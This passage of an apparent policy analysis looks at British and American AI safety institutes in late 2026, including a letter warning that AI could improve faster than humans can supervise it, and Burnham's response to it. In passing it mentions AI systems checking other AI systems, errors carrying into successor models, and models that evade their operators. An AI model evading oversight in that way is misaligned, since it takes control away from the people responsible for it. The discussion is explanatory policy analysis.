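| Published evaluations | Joint tests with the US institute | Trends report and tests of newer models | Joint tests with the British institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro in April; model reports then stopped |

The British institute is well funded but has no legal power to demand access to models, so it can test only what companies agree to show it. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report with Burnham in the House of Commons.

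### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, the institute's two directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about recursive self-improvement. The next day, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published the full text that afternoon as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They warned that, without a change of direction, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and restrain it. They said they believed this but were far from certain.

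Their evidence came from three years of tests and from data shared by companies and independent researchers. Inc. Russia reports the main figures. Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that each day did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

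The directors' argument did not depend on full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. An error that those systems miss can then affect the next model, which may help build and check the one after it. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn of a dangerous ability late.

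They presented the letter as a judgement by specialists under uncertainty, and they also gave reasons for doubt. A shortage of computing power or training data could slow progress, and AI systems still struggle to interpret ambiguous results. Many of the figures are companies' own estimates. A sixfold working day of agent output measures activity, and much of that output could be of little value.

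Burnham was less guarded, telling the committee that the prospect of AI building AI without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by a committee member, this is the prime minister's own comment between two quotations. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, attributes the phrase to the institute, so within a day a hedged opinion had become a firmer one under the institute's name.

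### Decisions and intentions in London

Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed four principles: control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He wants the G20 to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The table sorts the measures in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* by how far the government had committed to each.

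| Measure | Status on 30 November 2026 | What still had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI | Decision | Meetings and decisions that bind departments |
| Investigation and reviews of government cyber defences | Decision | Findings, then repairs |
| Extra Budget money | Decision, taken in October | Spending |
| Draft international standards from the institute | Promise, due before the G20 meeting in Miami | Publication, then voluntary adoption |
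| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Intention to pass it | Votes in Parliament |
| Cyber rules for government services | Promise of an amendment requiring a review | The amendment, the review and a decision |
| Independent evaluation of companies' models | Request to companies and offer of help | Companies' consent |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal for November 2027 | Agreement by G20 governments |

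The firm decisions mostly concerned cyberattacks and the organisation of government. Every measure that would directly restrain a developer depended on someone else's consent. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it is not a law on frontier models. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating in the country.

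The Cabinet committee could be the most important of these measures, because departments often disagree about AI and a prime minister can settle their disputes. It could also lapse after a few meetings. The compact faces a larger obstacle in the United States. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026), and an agreement on frontier AI without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies.

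### Incidents, experts and elections

The November letter cannot explain the British decisions that came before it. Burnham said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, and Healey announced the institute's funding about five weeks before the directors wrote the letter. Burnham also spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, a day before the letter's date. His office had probably already planned the statement and wanted an expert document to support it. The 2023 extinction statement also came after the first funding.

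Cyberattacks are a strong rival explanation. In the week before the hearing, an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested AI tools had been used. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that investigators had not established who was responsible. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise may reflect victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

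The attack on the department is a good explanation for the reviews of government computers, but a weaker one for Burnham's warning about machines that build their successors, because the attackers were presumably people with better tools. For that warning, he relied on the institute and the heads of the companies. Without the loss-of-control narrative, he could have treated the events of November as unusually severe hacking.

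Diplomatic ambition is another possible motive. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, writes that the prime minister wants Britain to lead in a year that will matter greatly for AI regulation. According to The Straits Times, Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since he took office in July. This suggests he was responding more to recent events and advice than to a long-held belief, which fits Haas's account of how experts gain influence. The summer's break-ins had already led members of Parliament to ask ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in correspondence that UK Parliament published. A parliamentary report with similar principles had appeared two weeks before the hearing.

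The experts had built their position over years. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak on AI in 2023 and was still there to write to a Labour prime minister. Burnham credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute. This is good evidence for the explanation in which an organisation outlasts the people and enthusiasm that created it. By late 2026 the institute was also producing the warnings that ministers responded to. It had an interest in how they responded, because a government that fears AI is more likely to fund an institute that studies it.

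Both governments saw the same break-ins, and most of the companies involved were American. Yet the British government increased its institute's funding, while the US government left its centre with $10 million and no permanent head. Incidents alone cannot explain that difference. Trump's commitment to winning a race with China and the industry's economic importance in the United States are both part of the explanation. Party conflict explains less than one might expect, because Republicans and Democrats on the House committee voted together for the centre.

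The approaching midterm elections of 3 November gave Trump a reason to act. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* cites a poll in which 79 percent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models, and 73 percent said they would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood. The accord came five weeks before the vote and two weeks after Trump had dismissed guardrails. It let him respond to the public's concern without a law the companies would dislike. The new name suggests he thought AI's main problem was its image.

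The timing is suggestive but proves little. The Associated Press links the same policy changes to the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could destroy humanity. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents had also been in the news since July. The resignation or the incidents could have led to a White House meeting even without an election. The Force's deadline falls after the election, which gives a partial test, because Trump has little reason to adopt its recommendations in 2027 if he wanted only to reassure voters.

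### Whether security language protected the work

The case that national security language protected an institute is strongest in the United States. The administration had revoked Biden's order and mocked AI safety, and it could easily have closed a small institute with "AI Safety" in its name. Instead it kept the tests for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and Congress kept funding them. In their March 2025 requests, the companies were already citing national security as a reason to keep testing. No public document shows that Lutnick meant to close the institute and changed his mind, so it is plausible but unproven that this language saved it.

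The work needed less protection in Britain, where the Labour government had inherited the institute, supported it and talked of giving it legal powers. Security language may have helped the institute's relations with Washington, and perhaps saved it from a quarrel over free speech. The clearer benefit was that ministers and intelligence officials knew what to do with a finding about cyberattacks, which they could take to the people who defend computer networks. The institute reported that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months and, by February, was doubling in under five. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8-fold a year, and doubling every five months means growing about 5.3-fold.

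The change of language narrowed the work in both countries. Britain stopped working on bias, and the Americans removed fairness and then stopped telling the public how models performed. Officials who favor secrecy can defend it more easily when the subject is national security. TechTarget describes an MIT-led survey of 272 experts on 24 categories of AI risk. Even with better safeguards, the experts gave five categories more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. A security institute would naturally study the first two and would have little to say about the other three.

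Another body can take up a subject that an institute drops. Healey's package included £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute to study jobs, productivity and living standards, but it listed nothing specifically for discrimination. Loss of control was easier to keep on the agenda because its advocates could describe a model that evades its operators as a security problem, and after July 2026 they had examples. People who study biased hiring software have had examples for longer, but their subject does not fit the work of the security agencies that now receive the findings.
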